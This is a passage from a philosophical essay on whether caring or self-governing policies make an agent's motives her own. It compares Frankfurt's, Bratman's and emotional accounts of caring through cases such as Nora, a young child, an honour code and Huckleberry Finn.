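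The modesty of the claim also affects which objections count against it. Franklin argues that a theory like Bratman's must meet two constraints, and that Bratman's can't meet both. The first is that an attitude has no authority if the agent is alienated from it. The second, the *scope* constraint, is that behind every self-determined action there must be some attitude with which the agent is identified. Franklin illustrates the second with Kevin, who is torn between giving his summer to philosophy and giving it to his family. In a moment of awakening, Kevin judges that giving it to his family would be best, and decides to do so. Franklin thinks Kevin determines this decision himself, although he was not already satisfied with a policy in favour of it.

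Bratman claims that his conditions are sufficient for self-governance, not that they are necessary, so Kevin isn't a counterexample. He may govern himself in some way the model doesn't cover, perhaps through his judgement of what is best. Cases like Hannah's challenge the claim of sufficiency itself. If someone can meet all the conditions and still be alienated from the motive that her policy supports, then the conditions aren't sufficient.

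It also follows that Bratman doesn't generally disagree that caring can speak for an agent. Franklin notes that Jaworska accepts Bratman's strategy of starting from identity over time and uses it to argue that people are identified with what they care about. He also notes that in 2000 Bratman thought his own account implied that people are identified with what they care about, in Frankfurt's sense of caring.

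## What caring is

Frankfurt holds that caring consists of desires and commitments, while most later writers hold that it consists of emotions. Someone can count as caring about something on one account but not on another, so it is hard to judge whether caring makes an agent's actions its own without first settling what caring is.

Suppose Nora has a younger brother, Peter, who drives a timber lorry over a mountain pass. She wants him to do well. On icy nights she is afraid for him, and when he rings from the far side she is relieved. She would not even consider taking a job that meant working against him. Nora plainly cares about Peter, but philosophers disagree about which of these facts make that true.

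### Wanting to go on wanting

Frankfurt (2004), in *Taking Ourselves Seriously; Getting It Right*, shows how a person can want something without caring about it. His example is a man sitting idly at a table who feels like flicking away a crumb. The man is willing to act on this desire, and no other desire opposes it. But he wouldn't mind if it vanished before he moved his hand, because he has no interest in keeping the desire, not because the crumb is a low priority.

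Someone who cares about a thing wants it and also wants to go on wanting it, at least until he has got it. He would regard neglecting the desire as a lapse, and he would tend to try to revive it if it began to fade. Frankfurt calls this a commitment to the desire, and he thinks it helps to integrate a person across time. Nora has this commitment. If she realised at the end of a busy spring that she had hardly thought about Peter, she would be dismayed and would ring him.

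The crumb example is also a problem for a simple version of the view that caring gives motives their authority. If a motive has authority only when it comes from something the man cares about, his wish has none, even though he is not alienated from it. Most of the motives behind everyday acts such as humming, stretching and straightening pictures would also lack authority. A defender could reply that caring matters only when a person's motives conflict, or when something depends on which one he acts on.

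### Love and the will

Frankfurt holds that what a person cares about is not always up to him, so he may be able to decide to care about some things. Love is one kind of caring. It is a concern for the existence and good of something for its own sake. The lover cares about that particular thing, would accept no substitute, and takes its interests as her own. Frankfurt makes a stronger claim about love, which is that no one can start or stop loving just by deciding to. Nora can still do things that make her love for Peter more or less likely to last, such as visiting him often or moving abroad.

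A lover can't stop loving just by deciding to, and an unwilling addict can't get rid of his craving that way either, so Frankfurt has to explain why love isn't another compulsion. He says that the addict submits unwillingly to a force from outside his will. The force that moves the lover, even if it is irresistible, is her own, because she is wholehearted in her love and couldn't bring herself to take the steps that would end it.

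This answer depends on Frankfurt's simplifying stipulation that a lover is never ambivalent. He admits that real people nearly always are, and that often the most we can say is that part of someone loves a thing and part of her doesn't. The simplification is harmless in a sketch of what love is, but it matters more when we ask whether love represents the standpoint of someone who would like to be free of it.

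Moran (2007), in *Review Essay on The Reasons of Love*, doubts that lack of immediate control shows much. He can't get to work just by deciding to, since that also depends heavily on the world, and trying to recall a name doesn't guarantee that he will. Belief is the better comparison. People can't believe whatever they like, but they are active in forming their beliefs because they reason about them. On this view, Nora could be active in caring about Peter even though she couldn't simply stop. Moran's point seems right, and it doesn't undermine Frankfurt's contrast between Nora and the addict, which depends on the fact that Nora stands behind her love, not on her inability to stop.

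### How love creates reasons

Frankfurt thinks children are valuable to their parents because their parents love them. Parents do not usually love their children because they have noticed that the children are exceptionally valuable. Love doesn't have to be based on reasons, but it gives the person who loves reasons to act. If Nora loves Peter and believes that snow chains would make him safer, she does not have to ask whether she has any reason to help him buy some. Part of loving him is counting such a fact as a reason and, other things being equal, as a stronger one than she would have for doing as much for someone she doesn't love.

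Frankfurt argues that nothing is important in itself. A thing is important only if it makes a difference, and since some differences are trivial, that difference must itself be important. We then have to ask what makes that difference important, and so on. Frankfurt thinks the series can end only in what someone actually cares about. Vitamins were important to the ancient Greeks, who had never heard of them, because the Greeks cared about their health. So a person has to find out what he does care about before he can ask what he should care about.

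Moran accepts that the inquiry has to start from a person's existing cares but denies that this gives the factual question any further priority. In science, people also start from their existing beliefs and go on to correct many of them. He adds that reasons for caring needn't be proofs. Nora might explain why she cares about Peter by saying that he makes her laugh and that they nursed their mother together. This makes her caring easier to understand, but she isn't claiming that everyone else must care about him too.

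Frankfurt allows that Nora can correct what she cares about if she finds that Peter is not the man she took him for, or that her love for him conflicts with something she loves more. But once she knows everything about him and herself, Frankfurt thinks there is nothing further for her to be right or wrong about. On this view, even the man in David Hume's example, who would rather see the whole world destroyed than have his finger scratched, makes no mistake. His will is deformed, and other people cannot make sense of him. Someone who thinks Hume's man is wrong about what matters will want a different account of where reasons come from.

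### How near this is to Bratman

Almost all of Frankfurt's account would be familiar to Bratman. Frankfurt says that a desire by itself gives a person no reason to act, only the problem of whether to accept it. He imagines suddenly wanting to kill the son he adores. This desire gives Frankfurt no reason to kill him, not even a weak one that better reasons outweigh. A person who accepts a desire gives its satisfaction some place among his priorities, and if he rejects it, he gives it none. Ruth did much the same when she gave her desire for revenge a weight of zero.

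Nora's commitment to her desire for Peter's good also resembles a self-governing policy, because it is lasting and concerns her own motives. Feelings are not essential to policies, and Frankfurt thinks they are not essential to love either. Strong feelings naturally accompany love, but he describes its core as "strictly volitional" and says it consists of desires, intentions, commitments and the like. Bratman could accept most of this account by treating the commitment as a policy.

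The two accounts would still differ over how such attitudes begin, since Nora could adopt a policy by deciding to, but she couldn't begin to love someone that way. The attitudes also have different objects, since a policy concerns how much weight to give a desire, while Frankfurt's commitment is to keeping the desire. Suppose Nora sings in a choir and, as long as she enjoys it, has a policy of treating her wish to sing as a good reason to keep Thursdays free. If she lost that wish, she would happily take up pottery instead. She values singing in Bratman's sense but doesn't care about it in Frankfurt's.

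### Fear, relief and grief

In *Caring, Identification, and Agency*, Shoemaker (2003) holds that to care about something is to be disposed to have emotions that depend on how it fares. Nora is afraid when Peter is in danger and relieved when he is safe, and she would grieve if he died. Because these are dispositions, she still cares about him when she is asleep or absorbed in her accounts. She can care about him without ever having had a desire about her own desires.

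Jaworska also explains caring in terms of emotional dispositions. In *Caring and Internality* (2007), she argues that caring requires neither reflection on one's motives nor evaluation of the thing one cares about, partly on the grounds that young children care about things. On Bratman's account, by contrast, a desire gets its standing from a policy about that desire. In *On Being Attached* (2016), Wonderly quotes Jaworska as saying that caring gives its object importance and can support stable intentions, plans and policies. On that view, any policies Nora has about Peter rest on her caring about him.

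Someone can feel strongly about a person without caring about him. Wonderly distinguishes caring from a kind of attachment in which someone feels that she needs a particular thing and is less secure and capable without it. A two-year-old can be attached in this way to a red blanket and refuse another that looks the same. In another of her examples, Olivia is obsessed with a colleague, Tim, and secretly keeps a photograph of him to get her through the days when she doesn't see him. When she learns that he plans to apply to a distant college, she sabotages his application.

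Olivia has many emotions about Tim, but they depend on whether she has him near her rather than on how he is doing. An account of caring based on emotions therefore has to specify which emotions count. If Peter found a better job in Canada, Nora would be glad insofar as she cared about him and would dread the move insofar as she was attached to him, and most sisters would feel some of both.

### A pattern with one focus

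Helm thinks we can understand caring only through rational patterns of emotions, taken as wholes. He distinguishes an emotion's *target*, which is what it is directed at, from its *focus*, which is the thing for whose sake the person feels it. When Nora is afraid of the ice, the ice is the target of her fear and Peter is the focus. When she is angry with the dispatcher who sent him out in a storm, the dispatcher is the target, but Peter is still the focus.

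According to Helm, emotions with the same focus commit a person to further emotions. Some of these commitments concern what she should feel later. If Nora feared the ice while Peter was on the pass, she ought to feel relief once he is over it. Others concern how she would feel if things went differently. If she would be delighted by his recovery from an illness, she ought to be dismayed if he got worse. Caring requires a pattern of emotions that extends reliably to new situations, so a single flash of fear for a stranger isn't enough. Desires and judgements also belong to the pattern.

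Helm says that a thing has *import* to someone when it matters to them. For Peter to have import to Nora is for her to have such a pattern of emotions focused on him. This looks circular, because Nora's fear makes sense only if Peter matters to her, and he matters to her only because of emotions like that fear. Helm replies that neither comes before the other. The circle would be a serious fault if he were trying to explain how each emotion arises, but he is describing how they fit together. The account also explains how Nora could go wrong by her own standards. If she felt nothing when she heard that Peter had been hurt, she would be failing to respond to something that matters to her. If caring were just a list of emotional dispositions, her lack of feeling would mean only that one disposition was missing.

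### Options that never come up

The accounts so far cover little of how caring affects a person's deliberation. Seidman (2008), in *Caring and the Boundary-Driven Structure of Practical Deliberation*, accepts that caring involves emotional dispositions much like those Jaworska describes, and adds that in competent adults it also involves thinking in certain ways. An adult who cares about something tends to see facts about it as reasons for action. She also tends to leave out of her deliberation any option she believes is incompatible with it. Seidman calls this last claim *Exclusion* and takes it to be true because of what caring is.

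An obvious objection is that intentions, rather than caring, explain why agents rule out these options. Bratman's plan to see his friend had already ruled out the afternoon limousine, and Nora presumably intends not to harm Peter. So Seidman looks for a case in which someone cares but has no relevant intention. He imagines that he cares about the survival of Tibetan culture but believes he can do nothing about it. Later, while looking for work, he comes across a job at a public relations firm that defends the Chinese government's role in Tibet. Normally he would not consider it. If he had no tendency at all to rule it out, we could conclude that he didn't care about Tibet.

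One might answer that he intended all along not to help destroy Tibetan culture. Seidman replies that cares, unlike intentions, don't have to be consistent. A young academic, for example, can care about publishing enough to get tenure and about spending time with her family, knowing that the two will often conflict. She may have to neglect one, but she is under no rational pressure to stop caring about it.

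Seidman argues that policies don't explain the exclusion either. A policy of never acting against her family would have to be consistent with her other policies, just as intentions must be consistent with each other. A policy of giving her family *weight* would avoid that difficulty, since she can give weight to her work as well, but then she would weigh each option instead of excluding it. The second half of this argument is less secure than the first, because Bratman allows for policies that rank one consideration absolutely above another, and these do exclude options. But Seidman is right that most people's cares aren't ranked that way.

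Cares also differ in depth, and Seidman uses this to explain why some plans are firmer than others. He intends to take Highway 280 to San Francisco, but news of congestion would change his mind. He intends to hear a talk on Friday, and he would reconsider only for something like his last chance to collect the tickets for a family holiday. He intends to repay money he borrowed from his brother, and he wouldn't reconsider that even if he had to miss the holiday. He hardly cares about the road, cares somewhat about the talk, and cares deeply about honesty and his brother. On his view, a deeper care has more and closer ties to the rest of a person's mind, so losing it would change the person more.

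### Four versions of Nora

These accounts agree about Nora as she is. To see where they disagree, we can change her in four ways.

- *Dutiful Nora* wants Peter to do well and is determined to go on wanting it. She counts his interests as reasons and helps him whenever she can, but nothing that happens to him makes her feel anything.
- *Reluctant Nora* has all the feelings and habits of the original. But Peter has stolen from her for years, and she would gladly take a pill that made her indifferent to him.
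- *Erratic Nora* also wants Peter to do well and means to go on wanting it. She is terrified when he is on the pass and feels nothing when he gets across. His wedding delighted her, and his divorce leaves her cold.
- *Thoughtless Nora* feels everything that the original feels. Then a haulage company offers her a job in which she would put Peter out of business, and it doesn't occur to her that this counts against taking it.

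The definitions seem to imply the following answers to the question whether she cares about Peter.

| | Desire with commitment | Emotional dispositions | Rational pattern of emotions | Emotions and deliberation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutiful | Yes | No | No | No |
| Reluctant | No, or only part of her does | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Erratic | Yes | To some degree | No | To some degree |
| Thoughtless | No, if caring here means love | Yes | Not fully | No |

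Seidman thinks a case like Dutiful Nora's shows that Frankfurt's two levels of desire are not enough for caring, and that valuing in Bratman's sense is not enough either. Frankfurt would reply that her feelings are irrelevant, and he has some support from antiquity. Wonderly retells Cicero's story that Anaxagoras, on hearing that his son was dead, calmly remarked that he had known his child was mortal, a response Cicero approved of. As Wonderly reads the Stoics, they thought that a father should care about his son, but they objected to the sort of desire that makes a person suffer when he can't satisfy it.

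If that is right, the Stoics thought that people could care without grieving, and advised them to. But Anaxagoras may well have worried about the boy and taken pleasure in him while the boy was alive. Dutiful Nora has never felt any of this. We would naturally call her loyal to Peter, or conscientious about him, but it would be rather strained to say that she cares about him.

The case of reluctant Nora matters more for the question of which attitudes count as a person's own. People do say "I wish I didn't care about him", and the emotional accounts allow that to be true. But if Nora can care about Peter and want to be rid of it, her caring begins to look like the addict's craving. This is the same difficulty that arose with Hannah's thrift, which she resented but went on living by. Frankfurt avoids it by making acceptance part of caring, but he then has to say that Nora doesn't care, or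 that only part of her does, even on nights when she is too frightened for Peter to sleep.

### Desiring, preferring and valuing

A desire, such as the wish to flick away a crumb, can involve no commitment or emotional disposition and may be gone in a second. Caring has to last for some time, so it would be odd to say that Nora cared about Peter for only five minutes.

A preference needs only a ranking of two options, so Nora can have one without caring about either option. She prefers the blue mug to the green one but would not mind if somebody broke both. She can also care without having a preference. She cares about Peter and her daughter but may have no answer if someone asks which of them should come first.

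Valuing is harder to relate to caring because philosophers use the word for different things. In Bratman's sense, Dutiful Nora can value Peter's good without emotion, if she has the right policy about her desire for it. Seidman uses "valuing" for caring itself, as does *Five Theses About Caring*. That paper defends the claim that to care is to value, and argues that caring is a distinct kind of state that can't be reduced to belief, desire or emotion.

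On almost any view, a person can also judge that something is valuable without caring about it. Frankfurt points out that people recognise the value of many things they reasonably take no interest in, because those things don't fit into their lives. Nora may think that medieval church music is magnificent and never listen to it. Seidman gives judgements of value a little more influence over caring. A reasonable person won't care about what she thinks is worthless, but she may care about only one of two things she thinks are worth caring about.

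### One attitude or many

Seidman asks why we should call caring one attitude if it involves fear, relief, grief, anger, desires, and habits of thought. This is hardly a problem for Frankfurt, who needs only a desire and a commitment to it and treats the emotions as natural accompaniments, but the other accounts need an answer.

On one view, nothing further unites the dispositions. *Do you believe in Deep Down?* (Jahn and Beck, 2023) describes a *surface-account* of valuing, on which valuing something is just having enough of the characteristic behavioural, emotional and deliberative dispositions to a sufficient degree. It contrasts this with a *layer-account*, on which valuing is an underlying mental state that represents the thing as valuable and normally produces the dispositions. Both accounts are about valuing, but in Seidman's sense of that word the same choice arises for caring.

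Their test case is Barak, who was a devoted partner to Abby until he became severely depressed. He no longer responds to her good or bad news, tries to settle their quarrels, or gives her needs special weight, but he still sincerely says that he values their partnership. He no longer values it on the surface-account, though he may on the layer-account. If a drug lifted his depression and his old ways of responding to Abby returned at once, many people would think that something had been there all along. A surface theorist could say that he had kept a different disposition, to respond to Abby *when he is not depressed*, but allowing such dispositions to count makes it easy to credit people with attitudes that never show.

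Svavarsdóttir (2020), in *Emotional Reactions and Ascriptions of Value*, gives a layered answer. She takes valuing something for its own sake to be a first-order conative attitude, roughly a motivating one, that grounds stable dispositions to feel, act and deliberate. This common source explains why the dispositions come together, but we have only named it unless we can say more about the attitude than that it produces them.

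Helm's requirements suggest an answer that doesn't need a hidden source, and Jaworska adopts it. Nora's fear and relief belong to one attitude because it would be irrational for her to feel the fear and then not feel relief when the danger passed. Seidman doubts that there are any such requirements. He thinks Nora's emotions seem to follow rules of coherence because she is responding to connected facts. The ice on the pass gives her a reason to be afraid, and Peter's getting across gives her a reason to be relieved. If she responds to each reason as it comes, her emotions will form the pattern Helm describes without any rule requiring her to match one emotion to another.

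Seidman therefore reduces caring to a pair of dispositions. Nora is disposed to attend to Peter, and so to notice facts that bear on him, and to respond to the reasons, real or apparent, that those facts provide. Her fear, her relief and her refusal to consider the haulage job are all instances of this. The theory also explains what is wrong with Olivia, who attends to Tim constantly but doesn't treat his plans as a reason to let him go. One odd result is that someone who is disposed to notice racism, and to respond with indignation and a desire to get rid of it, counts as caring about racism, though Seidman points out that we do say this in English.

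The theory works only if the reasons exist before Nora cares. Peter's danger must already be a reason for fear, one that Nora is disposed to respond to and a stranger isn't. Seidman can say that the stranger does nothing wrong, because most such reasons make an emotion appropriate without requiring it. Frankfurt would deny that the reasons come first, because he thinks Nora's love creates them. If it does, they can't explain what makes her love a single attitude.

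## Caring without policies and policies without caring

Most adults care about things and also have policies about them. Nora loves her brother and has a settled view of how much his needs should count, so we can't tell from her case whether the caring or the policy makes helping him her own action. Agents who have only one of the two, or in whom the two conflict, provide better evidence.

### Children and people with Alzheimer's disease

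Suppose Leo, who is nearly three, has a baby brother in hospital. Every morning for three weeks he asks whether the baby is coming home, and he saves him a biscuit. He is frightened when his mother cries after a phone call, and delighted when she brings back a photograph of the baby sitting up. Leo has no view about how much his brother's needs should count, and he couldn't say what a reason is.

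Jaworska starts from the observation that young children and people with Alzheimer's disease can care about things. She argues from it against Frankfurt, but the argument extends to Bratman:

1. Some young children and some people with Alzheimer's disease care about things.
2. What they care about is *internal* to them, which means that the motives it gives them are their own.
3. They do not reflect on their motives, so they have no policies about which motives to treat as reasons.
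4. Therefore a motive can be someone's own although he has no such policies.

Jaworska concludes that neither caring nor internality depends on reflection. It follows easily that neither depends on self-governing policies, because such a policy is an attitude towards one's own deliberation.

Frankfurt would reject the first two premises. He says small children, like nonhuman animals, are "wantonly unreflective". They do whatever their strongest impulse moves them to do and take no interest in what sort of creature this makes them. He thinks a creature that can't step back from its impulses can't make decisions or regard anything as an end. It can still behave intelligently. An insect dodging a hand keeps adjusting its escape to the circumstances without deliberating.

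This fits some of what Leo does. On the second Sunday, overtired, he throws the tower he has been building for his brother across the kitchen, then sobs because it is broken. But it doesn't fit the biscuit, which he wanted to eat, looked at for most of an afternoon, and kept to give away. Frankfurt could say that the wish to give it away was simply the stronger impulse, but the wish to throw the tower was also the strongest impulse at the time. The wishes differ because the first belongs with three weeks of hope, fear and delight about one person, while the second came from tiredness and was gone in a minute.

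That difference is the best support for the second premise. As Franklin notes, Jaworska accepts Bratman's strategy of starting from what holds a person together over time. Leo's caring holds him together on a small scale, since he is disappointed on Monday because of what he hoped on Sunday. He doesn't need an opinion about his motives for this to happen.

One of Frankfurt's remarks about adults also raises a problem for his view of children. He says that people ordinarily identify with their motives by default, so effortlessly that they seldom notice it. If an adult usually identifies with a motive without doing anything, it is hard to say what Leo has failed to do. Frankfurt could answer that an adult's acceptance counts because she can withdraw it. But Leo's inability to repudiate a motive doesn't make it any less his.

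Frankfurt may be more concerned with responsibility, since his remark about children comes in a passage on how people become responsible for their characters. Nobody thinks Leo is responsible for his character. Scanlon distinguishes deserving credit for a motive from having it as one's own, so we can agree with Frankfurt about responsibility and with Jaworska about ownership.

The third premise is more secure for children than for people with Alzheimer's. Imagine Agnes, a retired ward sister who no longer knows what year it is. When another resident of her care home is distressed, she leaves her lunch and sits with him. She may do this because she cares about him. But she may also still have a policy, formed in her twenties, of putting a patient's distress before her own comfort. She couldn't state it now, but Bratman doesn't require people to have their policies consciously in mind. So her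 case doesn't clearly separate caring from policies. It does make the second premise very plausible, since she has been kind in this way for fifty years. Leo has been kind for only three weeks, but he has never had a policy that could give his kindness its authority.

Caring and policies separate more clearly when an old policy has gone. Franklin-Hall describes Ms. Bell, to whom keeping certain things in the family once meant a lot. She now gives them to neighbours and friends with real joy. When her daughter Claire reminds her of what she used to want, she tends to make a joke and change the subject. Franklin-Hall asks whether her former values still bear on what is good for her, which is a different question from whether they speak for her. If she once had a policy about these things, it no longer guides her deliberation, so on Bratman's account it has lost its authority. If no policy has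 replaced it, the account identifies nothing that speaks for her, even when she gives happily. A caring theorist can say that she cares about her friends' pleasure, though her joy alone doesn't prove this, because caring also requires that she would be sorry if a present disappointed someone.

### What Bratman's reply concedes

Bratman can accept Jaworska's conclusion. He describes one robust kind of agency and claims only that his conditions are sufficient for it, so a child whose motives are his own in some other way is not a counterexample.

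Accepting this reply means accepting that authority doesn't consist in having policies. If Leo's caring and Ruth's policy about revenge both have authority, they presumably share some feature that explains why. Bratman suggests that both help to organise a life over time. But then policies are only one of the things that have this feature, and caring, which is another, appears much earlier in life.

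In return, he also gets an answer to Millgram's worry about how children could ever sort out the conflicting policies they copy. If Leo's cares already speak for him, he has the beginnings of a standpoint. At seven, Leo may find that his father gives great weight to winning and his grandmother to kindness. He can favour his grandmother's policy because of what he has come to care about, and this isn't circular, because he didn't need a policy in order to care.

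Another problem for Bratman comes from the way philosophers use models of agency. Millgram (2019), in *Bounded Agency*, observes that recent work has mostly tried to characterise an ideal agent, who need not be successful or morally attractive but is always fully an agent. Philosophers then state or assume that we should understand defective and incomplete agency by way of this ideal. Bratman can't treat Leo like that, because Leo's caring isn't a faint or unfinished policy, and caring more wouldn't bring him any closer to having one. Bratman can set children aside as a different kind of agent, but then his model doesn't explain what makes their motives their own.

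He can still hold that Ruth governs herself and Leo doesn't. Ruth noticed a motive she rejected and refused to give it weight, which Leo can't do. In *Perpetual Openness*, Evanston (2023) distinguishes between governing *from* the self and governing *the* self. Someone governs from the self when she acts from a self she already has, whose authority is already in place. To govern the self, she must decide what that self will be. Leo at most governs from the self.

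Evanston argues that structural accounts, in which she includes Bratman's, Seidman's and Shoemaker's, also explain only the first. This seems unfair to Ruth, who did change the standing of one of her motives. But she may have done so because her parents brought her up to despise grudges, and Bratman's conditions don't require her to have examined that upbringing. Evanston does not want her higher standard to decide who has political and legal rights. A demanding test of autonomy could deny rights to a large part of the adult population, and someone like Agnes would be at obvious risk.

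### The honour code

Millgram's objection concerns people who have policies but don't really believe in them. At some universities, he says, the honour code requires staff to pretend that students are not cheating. A professor is sure that a student didn't write his own essay, but she has to treat it as his work while the honour board holds its "trial". She knows the procedure is a settlement that staff and students negotiated in the 1930s after a long quarrel. The policy may control every inference she makes about the student, and she may be quite unwilling to change it, but she still thinks he cheated.

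Millgram thinks that many self-governing policies are like this. His reasoning goes roughly as follows:

1. A policy about reasons speaks for someone only if she takes it seriously and isn't play-acting.
2. She takes it seriously only if she thinks it is a good idea, largely because the things it treats as reasons really are reasons.
3. Policies exist to settle what value judgements leave open, so people normally adopt a particular policy because they needed some policy and this one would do.
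4. Someone who adopts a policy because it would do has not adopted it because the things it treats as reasons really are reasons.
5. Therefore people's policies do not normally speak for them.

The third premise comes from Bratman's own theory, as in the case of the driver with two equally good roads. Millgram thinks people are even more likely to have to pick when they choose policies about reasons. Even if all of someone's judgements about what is valuable are correct, they won't determine exactly how much weight she should give each thing for the rest of her life. If picking a policy in this way leads to play-acting, play-acting is normal.

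It also matters that the policy is hers alone. Suppose a department resolves to ignore applicants' strengths in history when hiring. A member who finds this silly can go along with it and remind herself that it is the department's policy. She can't distance herself in that way from a policy that nobody else shares.

Bratman can reply that his non-instrumental condition excludes these cases. The professor follows the code because it is part of her job, much as the nephew honours his family because his uncle pays him. She holds the policy only because holding it is useful, so it doesn't represent her own standpoint.

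This works for her but not for every professor. A colleague with a secure post might follow the code because she thinks a settlement that has kept the peace for decades deserves respect. She gains nothing from having the policy, so she meets the condition, but she is still pretending when she treats the student's work as honest.

The colleague's policy has two parts, and only the second is a pretence. The first is to set aside her own suspicions until the board has decided, and the second is to act as though she believed the student. A juror does something like the first when he disregards a confession that the judge has excluded. He isn't pretending, because he thinks a fair procedure is a good reason to disregard it. The colleague can be equally sincere about the first part of her policy, and to that extent it speaks for her.

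Millgram's argument fails at its fourth premise. A judgement of value can leave a range of weights open and still rule out the rest. Samuel, for example, can spend his Saturdays tutoring refugees or restoring a canal. He judges that a given amount of good done by tutoring matters between half as much and twice as much as the same amount done on the canal, and he can't narrow it down further. So he adopts a policy of counting tutoring one and a half times as much. He needed some figure, and 1.2 would have done. But he isn't pretending, because he does think that tutoring is a reason and that its weight is near the one he has given it.

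If his policy were to count tutoring five times as much, he would have to deliberate as though it mattered more than he believes it does. The honour code puts the professor in the same position. If she is 95 per cent sure that the student cheated, the code still requires her to reason as though there were no chance of it. The code is therefore a poor model for policies that settle what value judgements leave open, because it contradicts her judgement.

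Some of the worry remains. Suppose that one Saturday Samuel can either help a pupil before an examination, which scores 4, or fit a lock gate for the canal society, which scores 5. His policy multiplies tutoring's score by 1.5, which raises it to 6, so he goes to the pupil. If he had chosen 1.2, tutoring would have scored 4.8 and he would have gone to the canal. He can follow his policy with complete sincerity and still wonder why the result expresses *him*, since he might just as easily have picked 1.2.

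Five years later Samuel will probably not wonder about this. He knows his pupils, lies awake before their examinations and would hate to give them up. Bratman can say that the policy has gained authority by organising five years of his life. A theorist of caring will say that the change is that Samuel has come to care about his pupils. In most lives both happen together, so cases like his won't decide between the two accounts.

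Millgram's argument shows at most that a policy needs conviction, and an agent can have conviction without caring, at least if caring requires emotion. Dutiful Nora has no feelings about her brother, but she is sincerely determined to help him and thinks that his needs really are reasons. If her policy speaks for her, as it seems to, then emotional caring isn't necessary for authority either. Frankfurt can easily accept this because he counts her determination as caring.

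### The mother who could not give up her child

In "On the Necessity of Ideals" (1993), Frankfurt imagines a mother who concludes, after conscientious thought, that it would be best to give up her child for adoption. She decides to do so, but when the moment comes, she finds that she can't bring herself to give the child away. She has not reconsidered the arguments or changed her mind about them.

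Frankfurt describes the same kind of discovery in *Getting It Right*, the second of his two lectures of 2004. A person may think that an action is appropriate or even mandated, and then find, when the time comes, that he cannot go through with it. Frankfurt calls such an action *unthinkable* for him. He also says that people are often wrong about what they can bring themselves to do, because the will is as real as anything outside us and doesn't depend on what we believe about it. On this view, the mother finds out something about herself when she tries to hand over her child, and her refusal is her own.

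Bratman would look first at her decision. Suppose it rests on a policy of giving her child's prospects more weight than her own happiness, and she has revised neither the policy nor the decision. Her position is then like Ruth's if Ruth had decided to write the private letter and then exposed her colleague anyway. The policy represents where the mother stands, so by acting against it she has failed to govern herself.

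Both answers have a problem. Bratman has to treat the mother's love, when it stops her from giving up her child, much as he treats a craving. Frankfurt has to explain why she isn't just weak-willed, since a man who can't make himself go to the dentist hasn't discovered what he most deeply wills. Frankfurt answers that the man would like to be able to go, whereas the mother doesn't want to be able to give up her child.

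But her inability to do it doesn't settle this. She might go home relieved and never think of adoption again. She has then in effect dropped her policy, and Bratman can agree that it no longer speaks for her. Or she might go home believing that she has failed her child, and make another appointment for the following week. Then she isn't wholehearted in her refusal, so she no longer fits Frankfurt's account of how love differs from compulsion. The two accounts disagree only if she still thinks that adoption would be best but is glad that she can't go through with it. Even then, Bratman might say that she has an ideal of motherhood that conflicts with her policy, and so has no clear standpoint.

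It may also not be love that stops her. For Frankfurt, love is concern for the beloved's own good, so if the mother thinks adoption would be best *for the child*, her love gives her a reason to go ahead. What holds her back then seems closer to Wonderly's notion of attachment, which concerns having the child near her. Or she may care about their life together for its own sake, apart from the child's welfare. In that case, as with attachment, her policy itself came from caring about the child, so the case is not a simple contest between a policy and caring.

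### Huckleberry Finn

In Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, Huck travels down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. Huck has grown up believing that helping a slave escape is stealing from the owner. As they near the free states, his conscience torments him, and he sets out in a canoe to report Jim. Two armed men hunting for fugitives ask him whether the man on his raft is white or black. Huck tries to tell them but can't get the words out, and he says that the man is white. Then he tricks them into thinking there is smallpox on board. Afterwards he blames his failure to report Jim on his own weakness.

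Jonathan Bennett made the episode famous among philosophers in "The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn" (1974), which treats it as a conflict between sympathy and a bad morality. Nomy Arpaly has since argued that Huck deserves credit because he is responding to Jim's humanity, even though he doesn't believe this gives him a reason to act. The narrower issue here is whether the lie is Huck's own act or just something his feelings made him do.

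Suppose Huck has a policy of respecting owners' claims and giving no weight to his fondness for a runaway. If this policy speaks for him, he failed to govern himself when he lied to the men, and he is right to think himself weak. Few readers believe that. Bratman has a better answer, because earlier in the book Huck promised Jim that he wouldn't tell, and he meant to keep his word. Huck therefore has two conflicting policies and is satisfied with neither. Bratman no longer has to say that the slaveholders' morality speaks for Huck, but he can't say that Huck speaks for himself when he lies, since on this account Huck has no clear standpoint.

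Huck's next policy is very odd, because it is in effect a policy of having no policy. He reasons that he would have felt just as bad if he had given Jim up, so in future he won't bother about right and wrong but will do "whichever come handiest at the time".

It doesn't last. Much later Huck writes a letter telling Miss Watson, Jim's owner, where Jim is, and for a moment he feels clean. Then he remembers that Jim used to stand Huck's watch as well as his own so that Huck could keep sleeping. He tears up the letter and decides to free Jim, although he expects to go to hell for it. Huck now has a firm intention, and Bratman can say that it speaks for him even though he believes it is wicked. A defender of the caring account will answer that the same caring had already spoken for him in the canoe.

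The caring theorist has a difficulty too, since Huck's guilt is also an emotion with a focus. He reproaches himself for wronging Miss Watson, who has tried in her way to be good to him. So he seems to care about her, or about being good, as well as about Jim. The emotional accounts of caring imply that both cares are his, but not which one represents his standpoint when they conflict. Seidman might say that Huck cares about Jim more deeply. That is plausible, but we can't infer it just from the fact that he protected Jim.

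Our approval of what Huck did may also be influencing the verdict. We can test this by reversing the values. Clara lives in Ohio in the same years and has a firm policy of sheltering fugitives. One night a fugitive knocks at her door. The man hunting him is her uncle, whom she loves and who will be ruined if the fugitive gets away. She can't bring herself to open the door. Her caring overrides her policy, just as Huck's did. Yet hardly anyone would say that the real Clara is the one who kept the door shut. Unless the two cases also differ in structure, our verdicts merely reflect which act we think was right.

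### Ends from caring, weights from policies

If authority depends on both caring and policies, it has a different structure. On one mixed view, caring supplies a person's ends and policies settle conflicts between those ends.

Frankfurt already holds part of this view. He thinks that love provides people with their final ends, and that to know how to live they must also measure the relative importance of these ends. His example is someone who cares about both worldly success and peace of mind, and finds that pursuing one interferes with the other. Frankfurt advises him to learn more about what each involves, since it will often become clear which he loves more. He treats the ranking as something to discover, but sometimes there may be nothing to discover. Nora may never be able to say whether her brother or her daughter should come first, however well she gets to know them. If she has to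 choose, she can settle the matter with a policy.

In the sums that represented Ruth's deliberation, an option that would serve two ends to the degrees *a* and *b* has the score *ua* + *vb*. Caring determines which ends appear in the sum, and policies set the weights *u* and *v*. Leo has only one end that matters here, so he needs no policy, and saving the biscuit is still his own act. Samuel has two, and his policy determines how to weigh them.

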